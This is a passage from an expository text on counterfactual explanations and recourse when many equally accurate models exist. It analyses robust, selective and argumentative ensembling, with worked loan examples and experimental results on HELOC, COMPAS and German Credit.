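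Failure to transfer is more troubling when the models rely on entirely different features, as with the two credit models, where one used gender and the other used income and tax payments. But the failure alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement caused it, so someone has to compare the models to find out.

### A true explanation can be bad advice

One reply to Hancox-Li is that the applicant asked why this lender refused them, and the counterfactual answers that question correctly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set (2026)* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual behaviour. By that standard, a valid counterfactual for the deployed model is faithful whatever other models would have decided.

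Wachter and colleagues held this view from the start. They wanted lenders to compute counterfactuals on the model that made the decision, and to keep records of that model if they planned to compute them later. They acknowledged that changes in circumstances might make a counterfactual a poor guide to the future, but thought it would be just as useful for understanding the past decision. It is also just as useful for contesting that decision. If a counterfactual shows that a higher income would have secured the loan, and the lender had recorded the applicant's income incorrectly, the applicant has grounds to object, whatever another model would have done with the correct figure.

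Requiring an explanation to satisfy other models can even make it a worse description of the decision. In the earlier loan example, the lender's model subtracts twice the debt from the income, and the applicant could satisfy it by clearing a debt of 5. The equally accurate rival model required an income rise of 5 instead. The smallest change that satisfies both, measured by the sum of the changes, is to earn about 3.3 more and owe about 3.3 less. This is sound advice if either model might be in use, but it is a misleading account of why the first model refused the loan, because that model didn't require any rise in income.

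A counterfactual can help someone understand the decision boundary near their own case, or it can recommend an action. Pawelczyk and colleagues separate these two purposes, and their study of multiplicity deals only with recommendations. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, go further and argue that recourse is not an explanation problem. Advice to pay off a debt may help an applicant even if their age counted for much more in the decision, but it then hides the main reason from them. *Explanation Hacking (2024)* argues that the trend towards recourse carries ethical dangers and that explanations should aim at understanding.

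If the two purposes are separate, much of the case for transfer applies to the advice. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that recourse is valuable because it works across a range of circumstances. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to support a family. They can't plan that far ahead if the advice works only for networks trained from one random seed.

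Transfer is still only a small part of what makes advice good. Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind the belief that these explanations are useful:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. In practice, someone who changes jobs to raise their income also resets their length of employment, and the same model may reject them for that.
- The training data show how to compare changes in different features. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, and neither figure measures the applicant's effort.
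- The decision can be treated separately from the rest of the person's life. Advice to stay in a job is poor advice for someone who needs the health insurance that a new job offers.
- The model is stable over time, always rewards further movement in the recommended direction, and has only two outcomes. A real lender also sets an interest rate, and the change that secures an expensive loan may be no guide to getting a cheap one.

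Only the part about stability concerns which models a counterfactual has to be valid for. A counterfactual could be valid for every competing model and still fail for any of the other reasons.

### Having the lender honour its advice

If its advice might stop working, a lender could commit to honoring it. Wachter and colleagues suggest two ways of doing so. The lender could "artificially freeze" the model for each applicant and use it again when they return, or it could agree by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a proposal that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, but Wachter and colleagues say only that lenders could agree to such terms.

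The two arrangements can lead to different results. Suppose the applicant clears the debt as advised, but their income falls from 30 to 28 in the meantime. The frozen model computes a score of 28, which is below the threshold of 30, and rejects them. A contract whose only condition was clearing the debt would require the lender to approve the loan.

Either arrangement can be expensive when the lender has a good reason to change its model. Barocas and colleagues mention recessions, and that many borrowers may change their behaviour because of the explanations themselves. A lender bound by old promises would then have to lend using a model it knows is out of date. The case for honouring the advice is much stronger when the new model is about as accurate as the old one, because the lender loses little or no overall accuracy by using the old model for a few returning applicants. Even then there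 is some risk, because people who follow least-cost advice end up right at the old model's boundary, and the model's overall accuracy is weak evidence of how accurately it classifies them.

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, propose a compromise in which the institution uses the counterfactuals it has already given out when it retrains its model. They are concerned with people who make the recommended change and then find that retraining has invalidated it. Jiang and colleagues report that adding counterfactuals to the training data makes them more likely to stay valid when the data later changes, but warn that it can unbalance the data, since a counterfactual is not a record of a real person.

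A lender's promise to honor an explanation covers only its own decisions, not those of other lenders. Similarly, a hospital that keeps its model fixed can promise a patient the same prediction, but not better health. When an institution makes the decision itself, though, its promise gives the applicant more security than any search for a change that is likely to work under other models.

### Choosing the explanation by choosing the model

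A promise does not address one part of Hancox-Li's argument, which I think still holds despite the reply. An institution with many equally accurate models can choose which explanations people will get by choosing which model to deploy. It might pick a model that appears to give race and gender very little importance, even though many equally accurate models give them more. Every explanation would then be true of the deployed model but would still leave the people who received it with a false impression.

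Hancox-Li supports this worry with an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani on a model that predicts whether to release defendants on bail. They asked people which factors such a model should not use, and the answers included race and gender. They then produced several explanations of the same model, all about equally faithful to its predictions. Participants found explanations that left out the objectionable factors much more acceptable. The experiment varied the explanation, not the model, so it shows that selective explanations can gain people's approval, but not that institutions choose their models for this purpose.

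Barocas and colleagues find the same kind of freedom even with only one model. A lender that explains how to qualify for a loan has to decide which interest rate the explanation should target, and it could choose the most profitable one.

Joint validity would limit this freedom, because a lender could no longer get a convenient explanation just by switching models. But the lender would still choose which models to include, and could leave out any that invalidated the explanation it preferred. It would also decide how to measure the effort a change requires and which of several jointly valid changes to recommend.

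Another response is to tell people about the alternatives. Hancox-Li suggests summarising how much each feature matters across all the good models. *Rashomon in the Streets (2025)*, a study of models for autonomous driving, proposes identifying the reasons that could lead a good model to a prediction instead of explaining why one particular model made it. Either approach would show when an explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of model, although an applicant would still want to know which reason applied in their own case. Offering more explanations may not increase trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that let participants explore several explanations, and most participants didn't trust it. Hancox-Li concludes that institutions should have to account for how they developed and selected a model as well as what the finished model does.

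## Majority voting and the explanations it selects

An institution with several equally accurate models can run them all and adopt the majority decision, which Jiang and colleagues call naive ensembling. However, the vote does not determine which counterfactual explanation to give. If seven of ten models reject a loan application, a counterfactual generated for one of the seven may not reverse the other six rejections.

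### From votes to explanations

Naive ensembling starts with each model classifying the original input. The decision with the most votes becomes the ensemble's decision, and the models that voted for it form the majority.

A good reason to combine models this way is that the vote is often more accurate than a single model. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, individual neural networks averaged 66.0% accuracy on German Credit, while a vote of 30 networks reached 70.9%. The gains on their other two datasets were less than one percentage point.

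To attach explanations, we first generate one candidate explanation for each model. There are then two simple ways to choose among the candidates:

- Augmented ensembling returns every candidate that belongs to a majority model.
- Robust ensembling returns only those of them that are valid for every majority model.

Both methods discard the outvoted models' candidates, which would tell a rejected applicant how to lose the loan.

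In symbols, let N be the set of majority models and cᵢ the candidate for model Mᵢ. Then

augmented candidates = { cᵢ : Mᵢ in N }

robust candidates = { cᵢ : Mᵢ in N, and Mⱼ(cᵢ) ≠ Mⱼ(x) for every Mⱼ in N }.

The robust list is therefore what remains of the augmented list after we test each candidate on all the majority models.

### Six properties of a good selection

Jiang and colleagues treat choosing models and choosing candidates as a single problem and propose six properties that a solution should have. In the table, "yes" means the method has the property for every possible input, set of models and set of candidates.

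| Property | Requirement | Augmented | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | The solution contains at least one model and one candidate | yes | no |
| Non-triviality | It contains more than one model | yes, given three or more models | yes, given three or more models |
| Model agreement | Its models all make the same decision on the original input | yes | yes |
| Majority vote | No other decision has more votes among all the models | yes | yes |
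| Counterfactual validity | Every candidate in it is valid for every model in it | no | yes |
| Counterfactual coherence | It contains a model exactly when it contains that model's candidate | yes | no |

The non-triviality guarantee holds for two-class tasks, where at least two of any three models must agree. Robust ensembling lacks coherence because it keeps a majority model even after dropping that model's candidate explanation.

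Non-emptiness and counterfactual validity matter most to an applicant, who needs to receive some advice and needs it to work. The case for coherence is more abstract. Jiang and colleagues regard a model's candidate as representing its reasoning, so they want to accept or reject the model and its candidate together. But if one change produces the desired outcome under every majority model, the applicant loses nothing when the other majority models' candidates are missing.

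Counterfactual validity applies to every candidate in the solution, so a solution with no candidates satisfies it automatically. A method can therefore have perfect validity and still leave many people without advice.

Non-triviality, coherence and validity conflict if the candidates are exact least-cost changes. Non-triviality and coherence together require at least two models, each with its own candidate, and validity then requires each candidate to work on the other model too. Both candidates can do so only if they have the same cost. Except in such ties, any method with all three properties needs candidates that go beyond the least-cost point.

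### An example with five models

Jiang and colleagues illustrate both methods with five models, three of which reject an application and two of which accept it. The majority models' candidates are c₁, c₂ and c₃. Jiang and colleagues do not say how models 4 and 5 classify these candidates, but the conflicts they list in their extended example imply that both models reject all three.

| | Original | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
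|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Model 2 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| Model 3 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Model 4 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Model 5 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Vote | reject, 3–2 | reject, 3–2 | reject, 3–2 | reject, 3–2 |

Augmented ensembling returns all three candidates, although each fails on at least one majority model. Candidates c₁ and c₃ fail on model 2, and c₂ fails on model 1. Robust ensembling returns none, because no candidate works on all of models 1, 2 and 3.

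With the same votes, a better selection would be models 1 and 3 with their candidates, c₁ and c₃. Both models accept both candidates, so this selection would have all six properties. Augmented and robust ensembling can't return it because they always keep the whole majority, including model 2. Argumentative ensembling, covered in the next section, can leave a model out.

Even that solution would not get the applicant the loan if the bank kept using all five models. Models 4 and 5 accepted the original application but reject both changed applications, so the vote stays at 3–2 against. Models can switch from accepting to rejecting when a change affects several features at once. For example, moving to a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets their length of employment, which may lead to a rejection from a model that relies on the latter.

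### Why the majority splits

Whether a model is in the majority depends only on its decision for the original input, so membership is very weak evidence of where its decision boundary lies in the direction of a proposed change. One majority model may change its decision after a small rise in income, another only after a large one, and a third after a reduction in debt.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found similar disagreement about which features most influenced a network's prediction. They measured influence by the gradient, which is how the network's output responds to a small change in each feature. On the German Credit dataset, two networks trained from different seeds shared on average 27% of their five most influential features for the same person. Two different people classified by the same network shared 20%. On the Adult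 dataset, networks trained from different seeds shared 83%, so the disagreement is much less severe on some tasks.

They also prove that two models can make the same decision on every possible input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. Any counterfactual valid for one such model would still be valid for the other, because validity depends only on decisions. A search that follows the gradients might propose different changes for the two models, but either change would work for both. Transfer can fail only if the models make different decisions on some input, and a vote on the original input does not test for this.

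### What happened with 150 networks

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on HELOC, COMPAS and German Credit. For each dataset, they trained 150 neural networks on 80% of the records, varying the random seed, the training split and the sizes of the two hidden layers. They then drew five random sets each of 10, 20 and 30 networks. Up to 500 of the remaining records served as test inputs. A nearest-neighbour method, which starts from real records with the opposite decision, generated one candidate for each network. These candidates are always valid for their own network, so they can fail only on other networks.

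Augmented ensembling satisfied counterfactual validity for almost none of the test inputs. Robust ensembling satisfied it for all of them, but only because the property counts as satisfied when a method returns no explanation, which robust ensembling did for up to 70% of inputs.

Candidates may still transfer often despite the near-zero figure for augmented ensembling, because an input counts as a failure if any candidate fails on any majority model. Suppose ten models agree on an input, and each model's candidate has an independent 95% chance of being valid for each of the other nine models. The chance that all 90 checks succeed is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. A single candidate still has a 63% chance of passing its own nine checks.

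The measure becomes even stricter as the set grows. With 28 agreeing models there are 756 checks, so even with a 99% transfer rate, all of them would succeed for only about one input in 2,000.

A better measure is the average share of majority models for which a candidate is valid. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) already reported this measure for an experiment of the same design. The table also gives the average size of the majority and the share of inputs for which robust ensembling found nothing.

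| Dataset | Networks | Share in the majority | Average validity of candidates | No robust explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 10 | 94% | 66% | 34% |
| HELOC | 20 | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| HELOC | 30 | 94% | 62% | 41% |
| COMPAS | 10 | 98% | 57% | 51% |
| COMPAS | 20 | 98% | 54% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 30 | 98% | 53% | 56% |
| German Credit | 10 | 82% | 76% | 44% |
| German Credit | 20 | 81% | 73% | 62% |
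| German Credit | 30 | 81% | 73% | 70% |

So the candidates did transfer poorly, failing on between a quarter and nearly half of the majority networks, compared with 5% in the hypothetical example.

The averages seem to fall slightly as the set grows, possibly because they include each candidate's own network. That network always accepts the candidate, which raises the average more in a small set. Without that network, the transfer rate is about 61% on HELOC, 52% on COMPAS and 72% on German Credit, and it barely changes with the number of networks.

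The table also shows that networks can agree on the original input and still disagree on the change. The COMPAS networks were nearly unanimous about the original inputs, but their candidates had the lowest validity, while the German Credit networks disagreed most and had the candidates with the highest validity. Three datasets are too few to establish that greater agreement generally goes with lower validity, but they do show that a large majority does not guarantee good transfer.

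Robust ensembling did better than we might expect from these transfer rates. If each COMPAS candidate had an independent 52% chance of working on each of nine other networks, it would work on all nine about 0.3% of the time. With ten candidates, at most 3% of inputs would have one that worked on every network, but robust ensembling found one for 49%. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain candidates and inputs. We would expect this if some networks require larger changes than others, since a change large enough for the strictest network will often work on the rest.

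With 30 networks, inputs that received at least one robust explanation received an average of about six on HELOC, between two and three on COMPAS, and nine on German Credit. Exact least-cost candidates could produce these averages only if some were tied. The nearest-neighbour method may produce many ties, because several networks can share the same nearest record.

Jiang and colleagues expected the number of surviving candidates to drop as the set of networks grew, since each candidate has to satisfy more networks. The share of candidates that survived fell, but among inputs with at least one survivor, the average number of survivors rose on all three datasets. On HELOC it went from about three with 10 networks to six with 30. A larger set adds new candidates as well as new checks, so the failure rate doesn't have to rise. On COMPAS it fell from 60% to 56% between 20 and 30 networks.

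An applicant may still be able to satisfy the majority when the result is empty, because an empty result shows only that none of the candidates does so. In the earlier two-model example, each model rejected the other's nearest counterfactual, but both accepted a point only about 5% further away. Robust ensembling could not have found that point because it only chooses from the existing candidates.

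### What it takes to reverse the vote

If the bank continues to decide by majority vote, the applicant doesn't need approval from every model that voted to reject the original application. The outvoted models will also vote on the changed application, and they may approve it.

Suppose five models each approve applicants whose income reaches a threshold, and the thresholds are £31,000, £33,000, £35,000, £37,000 and £39,000. An applicant who earns £34,000 loses the vote 3–2. The majority models' candidates are incomes of £35,000, £37,000 and £39,000. At £35,000 the vote is already 3–2 in favour, so all three candidates would secure the loan.

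Augmented ensembling still violates counterfactual validity here, because two majority models reject an income of £35,000. Robust ensembling returns only one counterfactual, an income of £39,000, which requires a rise of £5,000 when £1,000 would be enough.

In general, suppose r of n models reject the application, where r is more than half of n. After the change, s of these models switch to accepting, and k of the models that accepted the original continue to accept. The applicant wins the vote if

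s + k > n/2.

Robust ensembling requires s = r. Because r is more than n/2, a candidate that meets this requirement wins whatever the other models do, but meeting it is rarely necessary to win. In the five-model example from Jiang and colleagues, s is 2 for every candidate, and the applicant loses because k is 0. If models 4 and 5 had continued to accept, each candidate would have won the vote 4–1, but robust ensembling would still have returned nothing.

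The same may have happened often in the experiment. With 30 German Credit networks, the majority contained about 24 on average. If the six outvoted networks keep their decision on the changed input, only 10 of the 24 have to switch to reverse the vote. The average candidate was valid for 17 or 18 of them. Many candidates therefore probably reversed the vote, even though robust ensembling found nothing for 70% of inputs.

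For COMPAS the margin is much narrower. With 30 networks, the average candidate was valid for 15 or 16, and reversing the vote takes 16. We can't tell from these averages how many candidates reversed the vote, since some may have been valid for nearly all the networks and others for very few. The vote on the changed inputs is not reported for either version of the experiment, though that result would matter most to an applicant facing the same ensemble.

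Robust ensembling's stricter requirement makes more sense if the bank may stop voting and deploy one model at a time. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) distinguishes this case from recourse for an ensemble's combined prediction. If the bank picked the model at random from the majority, the applicant's chance of success with a randomly chosen candidate would be the average validity in the table, between 53% and 76%. A candidate from robust ensembling would raise this to 100%.

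Robust ensembling offers no such protection if the bank might deploy one of the outvoted models, because it never tests candidates on them. Jabbari looks for a change that every competing model accepts, including models that already accept the person. This would rule out c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the five-model example, because a majority model and both outvoted models reject each of them.

### Ties and close votes

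When an even number of models split equally, Jiang and colleagues choose between the tied decisions at random. They point out that Black, Raghavan and Barocas did not discuss ties when they proposed ensembling as a response to multiplicity.

Breaking ties at random makes the explanation hard to interpret. If the bank chooses at random for each application, someone who loses a tie could reapply with the same data and have a 50% chance of approval. A change that turns a 6–4 vote against the applicant into a 5–5 tie also gives them only a 50% chance. In Jabbari's experiments, people receive recourse if at least half of the models reject them, so a tie counts as a rejection. The bank could also use an odd number of models, which rules out ties between two decisions, but one model changing its decision would still reverse a 3–2 vote.

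Selective ensembling, which Black and colleagues introduced, abstains when the vote is too close. It trains n models from independently chosen random seeds and counts the votes for the two leading decisions. It then asks how likely such an uneven split would be if each model were equally likely to vote either way. For a split of a votes to b, this probability is

p = 2 · P(X ≥ a), where X is the number of heads in a + b tosses of a fair coin.

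The ensemble returns the majority decision if p is at most a chosen level α, and otherwise abstains. At the usual α = 0.05, an ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote gives p = 0.0625. The table shows the smallest majority that yields a decision and how often selective ensembles abstained when their networks differed only in random seed.

| Networks | Votes needed | Abstentions on German Credit | Abstentions on six other datasets |
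|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29% | 3–6% |
| 15 | 12 | 21% | 2–4% |
| 20 | 15 | 17% | 1–4% |

For any given input, a selective ensemble guarantees at most an α chance of returning a decision other than the one the training procedure would produce most often across all possible seeds. That most frequent decision may still be wrong, since most networks may make the same mistake.

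Black and colleagues compared 24 selective ensembles of each size with one another on every tabular dataset and found no test record on which two of them returned opposite decisions. Among 24 single networks trained on German Credit, at least two disagreed on 57% of records. The drawback is that selective ensembles give some people no automatic decision. If we count abstentions as errors, selective ensembles of 20 networks were 66% accurate on German Credit, compared with 75% for ordinary voting.

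This makes the original decision more dependable but does little to improve the explanation. With ten COMPAS networks, the majority contained 9.8 networks on average, so at least 90% of votes were 9–1 or 10–0. Selective ensembling would have returned a decision in all of those cases, yet the average candidate was valid for only 57% of the networks in the majority.

A bank could apply the same test to the changed input. With ten networks, it would recommend a change only if at least nine accepted it, which is stricter than requiring a majority but less strict than requiring all ten. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) follows the majority decision at five points along the path from original inputs to their counterfactuals. The majority decisions are largely uniform across the test samples at the start, mixed in the middle and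 largely uniform again at the end. The figures are counts of samples, not models, so they show where the majority decision changes but not how close the votes are.

Testing a candidate on the networks used to produce it would bias the result, because the network that generated it is certain to accept it. The guarantee applies to an input chosen without using the networks that vote on it, so the bank would have to train new networks for the check. A clear vote would then be good evidence that most networks from the same training procedure accept the change, but not that all of them do or that a different kind of model would.

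## Choosing the models and their explanations together

Robust ensembling found no explanation in the five-model case because it had to keep model 2. Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative, argumentative ensembling, which can leave that model out. It selects a group of models and a set of candidate explanations in one step, instead of taking a vote and then looking for explanations. The group's decision becomes the decision on the application.

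### Attack, support and defence

The method comes from formal argumentation, a branch of AI for working out which claims can be accepted together when some conflict. The basic version, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, considers only which arguments attack which others. Suppose A is "the shop is open, because the sign says so", B is "the sign is out of date" and C is "the owner changed the sign this morning". B attacks A, and C attacks B.

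A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends itself if, for every argument that attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A alone is conflict-free but does not defend itself against B. Adding C, which attacks B, keeps the set conflict-free and defends A. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends itself, and an admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it.

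Later versions also let one argument support another. If D is "a neighbour saw the owner change the sign", D supports C. Support also creates new attacks. D counts as attacking B because it supports C, which attacks B. Anything that attacks D, such as evidence that the neighbour was away, also counts as attacking C.

### Models and candidates as arguments

In argumentative ensembling, every competing model is an argument and so is every candidate explanation. Three rules connect them:

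- Two models attack each other if they make different decisions on the original input.
- A model and a candidate attack each other if the candidate is not valid for that model.
- Each model and its own candidate support each other.

The lender can also rank the models, for example by accuracy, simplicity or fairness. Each candidate takes the rank of the model it came from, and the ranking removes every attack by a lower-ranked model on a higher-ranked one. If higher-ranked models attack a low-ranked model, it can then be kept only if its allies attack those models.

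If several sets pass the tests, the method returns the largest and breaks ties at random. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues broke ties in favour of a set that matched the majority vote, if there was one.

With no ranking, the method is much simpler than it looks. Every attack runs in both directions, so any conflict-free set automatically defends itself. If we also require each model to enter with its own candidate, the only remaining question is which models are compatible. Models i and j are compatible if

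Mᵢ(x) = Mⱼ(x), Mᵢ(cⱼ) ≠ Mᵢ(x) and Mⱼ(cᵢ) ≠ Mⱼ(x).

Two models are compatible if they make the same decision on the original input and each one's candidate is valid for the other. The method returns the largest group in which every two models are compatible, along with their candidates. We could find this group without argumentation theory by drawing a dot for each model, connecting the compatible ones, and finding the largest set in which every dot is connected to every other. The theory is more useful once there is a ranking.

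In the five-model case, the only compatible pairs are models 1 and 3, which reject the application, and models 4 and 5, which approve it. The candidates for models 4 and 5, c₄ and c₅, describe changes that would lose the loan under both models. The vote was 3–2 for rejection, but the two groups tie at two models each. A random choice between them would give the applicant a 50% chance of approval, while the rule from the experiments would select models 1 and 3.

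### How a ranking can reverse the decision

Jiang and colleagues extend this case by ranking the models by accuracy and breaking ties by simplicity. The last column lists the models whose attacks remain, including attacks through candidates.

| Model | Decision | Accuracy | Simplicity | Rank | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 85% | 0 | 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | reject | 87% | 0.75 | joint 1 | 5 |
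| 3 | reject | 86% | 1 | 3 | 2, 5 |
| 4 | approve | 86% | 0.5 | 4 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | approve | 87% | 0.75 | joint 1 | 2 |

Models 1 and 3 no longer form a self-defending group, because neither can attack model 2 or model 5. Models 4 and 5 form one, because model 5 attacks both of the models that attack them. Model 2 can defend itself against model 5, but it is incompatible with every other model, so it forms a group by itself. The largest group is therefore models 4 and 5, and the applicant gets the loan despite losing the vote.

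This result is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy. If model 2 were 87.1% accurate instead of 87%, it would outrank model 5 and nothing could attack it. It would then eliminate all the others, and the method would reject the application based on that model alone. In a test set of 500 people, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is less than one correct prediction.

### What the selection rules guarantee

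The 2025 version of the method has four possible rules for which sets to allow. The d-preferred rule is the preferred test above, but it also counts the extra attacks that come from support. The s-preferred rule adds that a set may not attack an argument it also supports.

The difference matters because disagreement between two models doesn't make their candidates attack each other directly. Suppose one model rejects an application, another approves it, and both candidates are valid for both models. The d-preferred rule allows a set containing the two candidates and no models, which would leave the bank with two pieces of advice and no decision. The s-preferred rule excludes this set because the first candidate supports the first model and therefore counts as attacking the second model, which the second candidate supports.

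| Property | d-preferred | s-preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreement | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual validity | yes | yes |
| Non-emptiness | no | yes |
| Counterfactual coherence | no | yes |
| Non-triviality | no | sometimes |
| Majority vote | no | no |

The s-preferred rule always returns more than one model if a model that no other outranks is compatible with another model. The two rules differed little in the experiments on HELOC, COMPAS and German Credit, where the d-preferred rule almost always returned both a model and a candidate and was coherent for more than 95% of test inputs.

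The other two rules add nothing. Every d-preferred set is also stable, meaning that it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. If a d-preferred set failed to attack some of the arguments outside it, the highest-ranked of these could be added to the set. Attacks never run from a lower rank to a higher one, so this argument's only attackers would be ones the set already attacks and others of equal rank, which it can attack back. But a d-preferred set is already as large as possible, so no such argument can exist.

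A c-preferred set must contain everything its members support. Support exists only between a model and its own candidate, so this requirement keeps the two together, as the s-preferred rule already does.

All four rules can overturn the majority vote because they count compatible models, not votes. If eight of ten models reject an application but no two of the eight are compatible, the application will be approved if the other two models approve it and are compatible with each other.

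Jiang and colleagues describe losing the majority vote as a trade-off for the other guarantees, but a lender can avoid this loss. It could take the vote first, then look for the largest compatible group among the majority models only. The result would still contain at least one model and its candidate, and every candidate would be valid for every selected model. In the five-model case with no ranking, this selects models 1 and 3 without a tie. However, the group may be smaller, and it will contain only one model if no two majority models are compatible.

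### Accuracy and running time

The table shows average accuracy in the 2025 experiments with sets of 30 networks. The argumentative results are for the s-preferred rule.

| | HELOC | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 71.0% | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Majority vote | 71.6% | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| Argumentative, no ranking | 71.0% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Argumentative, ranked by simplicity | 71.1% | 85.6% | 68.5% |
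| Argumentative, ranked by accuracy | 72.8% | 86.9% | 71.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method finds valid explanations without compromising accuracy. That is fair for COMPAS, where the method is 0.1 percentage points less accurate than voting. On German Credit, it loses more than half of the accuracy that voting gains over a single network, and on HELOC it loses all of a much smaller gain. With ten networks, the method did better relative to voting. It was equally accurate on HELOC, 0.4 points more accurate on COMPAS and 1.1 points less accurate on German Credit.

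*Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier run of the same design, also using 30 networks. The method with no ranking was 0.2 points behind the vote on HELOC and 0.3 points ahead on COMPAS, but 2.7 points behind on German Credit, the same gap as in 2025. Only the German Credit loss looks dependable rather than noise, though that test set has just 200 people.

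The row for the accuracy ranking appears to combine both advantages because the ensemble always makes the same decision as the most accurate model. Jiang and colleagues prove that if one model outranks all the others, every s-preferred set contains it. They made sure that no two networks in a set had the same accuracy, so there was always a single top model. The selected models must all agree on the original input, so they all share the top model's decision.

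The figures in that row are therefore the accuracy of the best network in each set. They are also biased upward, because the networks were ranked by accuracy on the same test inputs later used to score the ensemble. A lender could get this accuracy by deploying its best network alone. The method adds a selection of other models and candidates that are compatible with that network.

Ranking by simplicity has a less drastic effect, since many networks tie for simplest. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the average simplicity of the selected COMPAS networks from 0.49 to 0.70 with 10 networks to choose from, but only from 0.48 to 0.55 with 30.

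Running time is not much of an obstacle at these sizes. Selection took almost no time with fewer than 30 networks, and the s-preferred rule was faster than the d-preferred rule because it has fewer sets to consider. Jiang and colleagues also timed sets of 50, 75 and 100 networks, where the time depended more on how many conflicts the dataset produced. These times exclude building the framework, which requires testing every candidate on every model. That takes 900 tests for 30 models and 10,000 for 100.

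Much larger sets of models could take too long to process. Finding the largest compatible group is a version of the maximum clique problem, which is NP-hard, so the running time can grow very steeply in bad cases. Jiang and colleagues say that going well beyond 30 models would require large-scale argumentation solvers.

### Should explanations overturn a vote?

Argumentative ensembling can side with a minority of models about a loan applicant because their explanations are more consistent with one another. Suppose seven doctors think a patient is ill but recommend different treatments, while three think the patient is well and agree about what would have changed their minds. It would be strange to send the patient home because the three are more united, since disagreement about the treatment is not much of a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

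Jiang and colleagues reply that a candidate gives information about a model's decision boundary near the applicant, and that a vote ignores this information. Models whose candidates are valid for one another probably have similar boundaries there, so a compatible group agrees on the reasoning as well as the result. This argument resembles Hancox-Li's point that a pattern found by many good models is more likely to be real. If seven models reject an applicant for seven unrelated reasons, some of those reasons may well be accidents of training.

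We can test this reply using the technical report, because Jiang and colleagues also measured how often the method agreed with the vote. With 30 networks and no ranking, the two made the same decision for 98.2% of inputs on HELOC, 99.0% on COMPAS and 94.3% on German Credit. Exactly one of them is right whenever they differ. If the method is right in a share p of these cases, then

vote's accuracy − method's accuracy = (1 − 2p) × share of inputs where they differ.

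On German Credit, the method is 2.7 points less accurate than the majority, and the two differ on 5.7% of inputs. This means the method was right about 26% of the time when it overruled the majority. The same calculation gives 28% with 20 networks and 47% with ten.

The other datasets have too few reversals to conclude much from. With 30 networks, the method was right in roughly 44% of its reversals on HELOC and 65% on COMPAS, but those reversals affected only about nine and five people out of 500, respectively. German Credit had the most reversals, though still only about 11 for each set of networks, and its results don't support the idea that compatible explanations are a better guide than the vote.

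I think the more serious problem is that the decision now depends on how the bank searches for explanations. Suppose that, in the five-model case with no ranking, a different search method gave model 1 a candidate that was not valid for model 3. Models 1 and 3 would no longer be compatible, so models 4 and 5 would form the only group of two. The rejection would become an approval even though neither the applicant nor the models had changed.

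Exact least-cost candidates would make this worse. Except where costs tie, no two models would be compatible, so every group would contain one model and the method would pick a model at random. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* also notes that the method depends on already having candidates.

Ties can affect the advice even when they don't affect the decision. With ten networks and no ranking, more than one group tied for largest on 26% of COMPAS inputs, 16% of HELOC inputs and 10% of German Credit inputs. The tied groups usually made the same decision. Jiang and colleagues suggest showing all the tied groups to the people responsible for the decision, which seems better than picking one at random without telling them.

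### When an excluded model decides later

Counterfactual validity covers only the selected models. If the bank selects models 1 and 3, an applicant who follows the resulting advice could still be rejected by one of the other three.

The selected group can be a small part of the set. With 30 networks and no ranking, it contained about 14 networks on HELOC, 9 on COMPAS and 17 on German Credit. Without any selection, an average candidate from the majority was valid for about 17 or 18 networks on HELOC, 15 or 16 on COMPAS and 17 or 18 on German Credit. So the guarantee covers fewer networks than an average unselected candidate is valid for. Selected candidates are probably valid for many of the excluded networks too, but neither version of the experiment measured this.

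Jiang and colleagues argue that requiring validity for every model is very conservative and may not always be feasible, so they require only that a candidate explanation be valid for the models that support it. This is a good reason to accept a weaker guarantee when no stronger one is available, but it doesn't show that the weaker guarantee is enough for the applicant.

The guarantee may not hold for a second application, even if the bank keeps the same models and method. Suppose the applicant follows c₁ and reapplies. Models 1 and 3 now approve, while models 2, 4 and 5 reject. The bank would generate new candidates for the new application, and if the three rejecting models were compatible, they would outnumber the two that approve, and the applicant would be rejected again despite following the bank's advice.

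The bank could prevent this by recording which models it selected and using only those when the applicant returns. Unlike a promise to keep one model, this would require the bank to keep a different group of models for each applicant.

Ganesh and colleagues offer another way for the institution to share the burden. If it is going to replace its model anyway, it can train several replacements and deploy one that honours the earlier advice. If the advice has a probability p of being valid for a randomly chosen replacement, the chance that at least one of k independent replacements honours it is

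1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

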